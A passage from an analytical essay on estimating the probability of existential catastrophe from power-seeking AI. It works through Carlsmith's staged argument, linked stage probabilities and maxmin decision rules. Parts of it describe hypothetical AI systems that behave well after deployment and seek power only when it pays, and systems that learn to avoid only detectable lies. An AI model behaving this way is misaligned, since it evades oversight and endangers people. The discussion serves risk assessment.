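which is almost exactly Carlsmith's figure. On learning that the systems will arrive before 2030, this person should move to 20%, not 7.9%. The "yes" at the first stage matters less than the date that comes with it.

Early arrival of advanced AI would plausibly make the later stages worse. In explaining his third stage, Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align (give safe goals to) an AI that can replace human AI researchers. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

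These are again judgements about stages that have never happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the 2026 update, had already given the third stage 75% as reviewers, so their pessimism about it didn't come from METR's data. If early arrival raises each of Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth values by a fifth, his total becomes 14%. If it lowers each by a fifth, perhaps because developers find these systems easier to control than he feared, the total is 4%, which is below his original estimate. Beliefs about those three stages therefore matter more than the near-certainty of the first. Making the second stage certain as well would raise his total only to 9.9%.

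### Which stages have counts

The AI chains resemble the nuclear and pandemic ones in that the evidence runs out towards the end.

| Chain | Stages with counts or measured trends | Stages that rest on judgement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis over Cuba | Crises (one) | Nuclear use, escalation |
| False alarms | Alarms, promotions to leader level | Decision to launch in a crisis |
| Laboratory pandemic | Infections (three or four per record) | Extinction |
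| Power-seeking AI | Progress in AI capabilities | Damage over $1 trillion, disempowerment |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Attacks without AI, test scores | How far test scores carry over to real attacks |

The spread of an engineered virus falls between the last two columns, since outbreaks of other diseases give some guide to it.

Carlsmith's first stage also rests on different evidence from Hellman's. Cuban-type crises can recur, so a longer record would narrow the range for their rate. APS systems can arrive for the first time only once, so forecasters rely on trends, which can remove all uncertainty about the stage within a few years. The equivalent for Hellman would be learning that a crisis had already begun.

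Analysts may eventually have incidents to count for the fourth stage, if AI systems cause smaller amounts of damage by seeking power in unintended ways. Carlsmith expected a good number of such warnings. But an analyst would have to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude, from incidents that cost millions of dollars to one that costs a trillion, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did from small attacks to the death of billions. People also respond to warnings, so the early incidents would change the rate the analyst wanted to measure.

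*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questions whether anyone has justified the particular probabilities that people cite in policy debates. The essay accepts forecasting as an academic exercise but objects to governments imposing burdensome restrictions, for example on openly released models, because of numbers that reasonable people can reject. This objection is strongest against the fifth stage of Carlsmith's chain, where the nine reviewers who answered every question gave probabilities from 0.5% to 95%. It is much weaker against the baseline of a cyberattack model, which an analyst can check against past attacks.

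## Rebuilding an AI estimate with linked stages

How hard it is to align AI systems, or give them safe goals, is unknown and could affect three stages in Carlsmith's chain. If alignment is hard, safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones (stage 3), deployed systems are more likely to cause great damage (stage 4), and people will struggle to keep that damage from growing (stage 5). The example below splits the chain into a hard case and an easier one. Its numbers average out to Carlsmith's values, but they are only illustrative and nobody has estimated them.

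### Two cases for one unknown

Suppose that, once the first two stages have happened, alignment is equally likely to be hard or tractable.

| Stage | If hard | If tractable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 70% | 10% | 40% |

The other three stages keep Carlsmith's values of 65%, 80% and 95% in both cases, and these multiply to 49.4%. An analyst who multiplies the averages gets his original total:

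49.4% × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 5.1%.

The linked calculation multiplies within each case first, and averages only at the end:

hard: 49.4% × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 21.8%

tractable: 49.4% × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2%

total: 0.5 × 21.8% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 11.0%.

The total more than doubles, although the average for every stage stays the same. About 99% of the total comes from the hard case, where all three stages are likely.

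### Finding the right conditional values

The chain rule also gives 11.0% if the analyst enters probabilities conditional on the earlier stages. The 5.1% is wrong because it uses averages instead. The 65% and 40% for stages 4 and 5 weight the two cases equally, but the cases are no longer equally likely once stage 3 has happened.

Stage 3 happens with hard alignment 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the time and with tractable alignment 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the time. Once it has happened, the probability that alignment is hard is therefore 35/40, or 87.5%. The right value for stage 4 is

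0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.84.

If stage 4 happens too, the probability that alignment is hard rises to 94%, so the right value for stage 5 is

0.94 × 0.7 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.66.

With 84% and 66% in place of 65% and 40%, the six values multiply to 11.0%.

Carlsmith's 5.1% is still the right product if his 65% and 40% already allow for what the earlier stages would reveal, as he intended. For example, someone might give stages 3 to 5 probabilities of 70%, 70% and 42% if alignment is hard, and 10%, 30% and 5% if it is tractable. The correct conditional values are then 40%, 65% and 40%, and the linked total is 5.1%.

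An analyst can find out which kind of number a forecaster has given by asking for the probability in each case separately. If the forecaster says 65% for stage 4, then 90% if alignment is hard and 40% if it is tractable, the 65% is an average over the two cases.

Carlsmith's replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* are some evidence that his value for stage 5 was too low in this way. He said he had been thinking about revising it, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses control may overlap more than he had assumed. Raising stage 5 alone from 40% to 66% would increase his total to 8.5%. His later estimate of more than 10% is close to the 11.0% here, but that isn't evidence that he reasoned this way.

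### Choosing the common factor

Soares argued in the same exchange that if a world has already passed through one or two surprising stages, some underlying force probably makes the others likely too. Carlsmith replied that a good argument should make such a force a separate premise. For Trump's nomination, the premise might be that Trump is a really effective campaigner. The argument would also have to cover the worlds where he wins without being one, as the 0.2% for the tractable case does here.

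Carlsmith didn't think every chain has a hidden force linking its stages. His example of one that doesn't is winning the lottery shortly before being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. These events are unrelated, so an analyst should just multiply their probabilities.

He also doubted that alignment's difficulty is factually linked to how soon AI arrives or how well society responds to trouble. That supports leaving stage 1 out of the two cases, but it weakens the link to stage 5, which depends partly on society's response. His best candidates for such links were based on who is right. For instance, if Yudkowsky is right about alignment, he is more likely to be right about the rest. This would be shared uncertainty rather than dependence between events, but the calculation is the same, with "the pessimists are right" in place of "alignment is hard".

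The link to stage 5 depends only partly on who is right. Carlsmith writes in his report that failures may keep getting worse, even while society watches, if nobody has solved the basic technical problem. People trying to contain a dangerous system would need a safe one that could compete with it, and that is harder to build if alignment is hard.

### Changing the odds and the cases

The even odds were also an assumption. The next table varies them and keeps the stage probabilities within each case fixed.

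| Probability that alignment is hard | Averages multiplied | Linked total | Linked total divided by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 4.5% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 5.1% | 11.0% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 13.3% | 17.5% | 1.3 |

Ignoring the link between stages causes the largest error, slightly more than a factor of four, for an optimist who gives about a 10% chance that alignment is hard. The error shrinks as that probability approaches 100%, because there is less left to learn from the early stages. Soares, for example, entered 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% for the six stages, which multiply to 69%, and values that high have little room to rise.

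Linking the stages also makes the range proportionally narrower. The top is about 4 times the bottom in the linked column and 11 times in the other. This is because the linked total rises linearly with the probability that alignment is hard, whereas multiplying three averages counts that probability three times.

The straight line also makes the mean total easy to find. An analyst who is unsure whether to say 20% or 80% needs only the average of the possible answers. If that average is 50%, the mean total is 11.0%. Carlsmith told Soares that he doesn't like assigning probabilities to probabilities, and suggested asking instead where more thought would lead. The range from 20% to 80% can then represent the answers an analyst might settle on after another few months of work.

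The distance between the cases matters as well. The stage averages stay at 40%, 65% and 40% in all three versions below.

| Stages 3, 4 and 5 if hard | Stages 3, 4 and 5 if tractable | Linked total |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 75%, 50% | 30%, 55%, 30% | 5.9% |
| 70%, 90%, 70% | 10%, 40%, 10% | 11.0% |
| 80%, 100%, 80% | 0%, 30%, 0% | 15.8% |

If alignment's difficulty raises or lowers the probabilities of all three stages together, multiplying their averages gives too low a total, but the size of the error is less certain. The total could be slightly too low or only a third of what it should be.

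### Stages that pull against each other

A link between stages can also lower the total. The early warnings Carlsmith expects would come mostly from weaker systems, because more capable ones can predict what would get them caught. Some of the more capable systems might behave well long after deployment and seek power openly only when the risk is worth taking.

Suppose, then, that stage 3 has happened and the dangerous systems are equally likely to be loud or quiet. Loud systems go wrong early and in the open. They have a 90% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, but people then shut them down and tighten the rules, so the damage has only a 10% chance of growing into disempowerment. Quiet systems have a 40% chance of causing that much damage, but a 70% chance of disempowering humanity if they do. The averages for stages 4 and 5 are again 65% and 40%, but the linked total is

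49.4% × 0.40 × (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7) = 3.7%.

The total falls from 5.1% because great damage now raises the probability that the systems are loud from 50% to 69%. This lowers the right value for stage 5 from 40% to 28%.

Both kinds of link could hold at once. In the original hard case, an early, smaller failure might alert people before stage 4, and their response might lower the values for stages 4 and 5. The table shows the total, assuming hard and tractable alignment are equally likely.

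| Chance of an early warning if alignment is hard | Response halves both values | Response lowers both by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.5% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 9.4% | 10.6% |

A likely warning and a strong response together bring the total below the 5.1% from multiplying averages. Either one alone makes much less difference.

Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about how likely a disaster short of extinction was and how the world would respond to one. Carlsmith pointed to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which made several countries use less nuclear power. He thought that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, the world might ban AI research. Soares agreed that such an event might change things but didn't expect one, because few systems would be capable enough to do that much harm but too weak to kill everyone. He also predicted that COVID-19, which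 he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, wouldn't even end gain-of-function research, the kind of work the laboratory estimates cover. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling.

A response can also fail because it treats only the symptom. Carlsmith notes that if developers penalize a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. The early warnings then stop, and people conclude that the problem is gone. In the table, that would be a warning followed by a weak response or one that makes matters worse.

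### Acting on the mean or on the worst value

Suppose a measure would halve the risk and cost 3% as much as the catastrophe. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 6%. A government that maximizes expected value would adopt it if the mean is 11.0% and reject it if the mean is 5.1%, regardless of the range.

The range does matter under maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by its expected utility under the least favourable probability in a set. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown proportion. People offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn tend to prefer urn A, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability for urn B explains this, because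 black and red can't both be less than 50% likely, but a set of probabilities does. If urn B might hold no black balls, the worst expected value of betting on black is zero, and the same goes for red.

They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if following this rule. One condition is a dislike of uncertainty. Someone who likes betting on black and on red equally in urn B must like tossing a coin to choose between the two bets at least as much as either one, since the toss gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn holds.

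When the option is a safety measure, the least favourable probability of catastrophe is usually the top of the range, although for a firm that sells fallout shelters it is the bottom. Suppose the measure that halves the risk costs 8% as much as the catastrophe. It is then worth having only if the risk is above 16%. The table gives five ranges from the same illustrative stage values. In the last three, stages 3 to 5 can each take any value between the tractable and the hard figure, with all values equally likely in the simulations.

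| How the analyst makes the range | Range | Does a maxmin government adopt the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Averages multiplied, hard alignment 20–80% likely | 1.2% to 13.3% | No |
| Linked cases, hard alignment 20–80% likely | 4.5% to 17.5% | Yes |
| Endpoint multiplication | 0.2% to 21.8% | Yes |
| 90% simulated interval, independent draws | 1.0% to 12.3% | No |
| 90% simulated interval, draws in step | 0.4% to 19.4% | Yes |

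The mean is no higher than 11.0% under any of these methods, so a government that maximizes expected value would always reject the measure. A maxmin government would adopt or reject it depending on the method, which the analyst may have chosen for convenience. If the maxmin government used the 40% at the top of Carlsmith's own range, it would pay up to 20% of the cost of the catastrophe.

Endpoint multiplication is the right method for a maxmin planner who has a separate set of probabilities for each stage and sees no link between the stages. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition of independence, the joint set for two stages contains every pairing of a probability from one set with a probability from the other, along with mixtures of these pairings. The worst pairing combines the worst value from each set, as endpoint multiplication does.

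When stages are linked, multiplying their high values can give a badly wrong total. In the loud and quiet example, multiplying the high values for stages 4 and 5 gives a total of 12.4%, but the risk is only 1.8% if the systems are loud and 5.5% if they are quiet. The 12.4% assumes the systems are both loud and quiet, which the example rules out.

The rule fits a simulated interval less well because it is meant for people who have too little information to settle on one set of probabilities. Someone who can put a distribution on every stage can also calculate a mean. Planning for the 95th percentile may still be sensible, but the theory gives no reason to choose it over the 90th or the 99th.

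### The objection about information

Critics often say maxmin is too pessimistic because one extreme probability can determine the choice. Its defenders can answer that the set need only contain probabilities the person takes seriously. The dispute is then about which probabilities to include, which is the question of how to make the range.

The more serious objection, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein make in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, is that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as turning down free information.

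A bet on an urn shows how. The urn holds 30 black balls and 60 others that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A player wins $10 if the ball drawn is yellow, and can also name black or red as a second winning colour. Naming red wins on exactly 60 of the 90 balls, so it is worth $6.67. Naming black might win on only 30, so its worst value is $3.33, and a maxmin player names red. Someone then offers to tell the player, before the choice, whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, black has at least a one-third chance, while red might have none, so the player would switch to black. That plan is worth only $3.33 when judged from the start, so a player who foresees the switch refuses the hint.

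In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that the player refuses the hint in order to stay committed to naming red, not because of any objection to information. The hint would do no harm if the player could hear it and still be bound to name red. Siniscalchi sees nothing irrational in giving up information in return for commitment. He holds that theorists can keep any two of three things: a fully general treatment of this kind of uncertainty, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people will want to carry out when the time comes.

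The reply shows that the behaviour is consistent, but anyone who applies maxmin to a chain still faces a practical problem. News about a chain arrives one stage at a time, as it has for Carlsmith's first stage. A government that follows maxmin may adopt a plan for the later stages and then want to abandon it when the next stage happens, even if the plan had allowed for what happened. It would have to decide beforehand whether to bind itself to the plan.

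### What an estimate should report

An analyst can't know which rule a reader will follow, so a published estimate should include enough for the reader to undo the analyst's choices. Carlsmith gives most of what a reader needs. He says his numbers are for 2070 and would be higher for a later date. He also lists catastrophes his premises could miss, such as one caused by systems that seek power despite being below his capability threshold. But he doesn't give the low and high stage values behind his 1% and 40%, so readers can't recompute those ends of his range with the stages linked.

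The table lists what to report, with the two-case example as a model.

| What to report | In the two-case example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI systems that seek power in unintended ways permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe |
| Period | From 2021 to 2070, as one probability for the whole period |
| Source of each bound | Stages 1, 2 and 6: Carlsmith's judgement, single values. Stages 3 to 5 and the 20–80% for hard alignment: invented for illustration |
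| Links assumed | Alignment's difficulty affects stages 3 to 5 but not 1, 2 or 6; early warnings have no effect |
| Routes omitted | Misuse of AI by people; accidental deployment of systems that nobody would have chosen to deploy; harm from badly aligned systems that don't seek power |
| Mean and interval | Mean 11.0%; 90% interval 5.2% to 16.8%, if every probability of hard alignment from 20% to 80% is equally likely |
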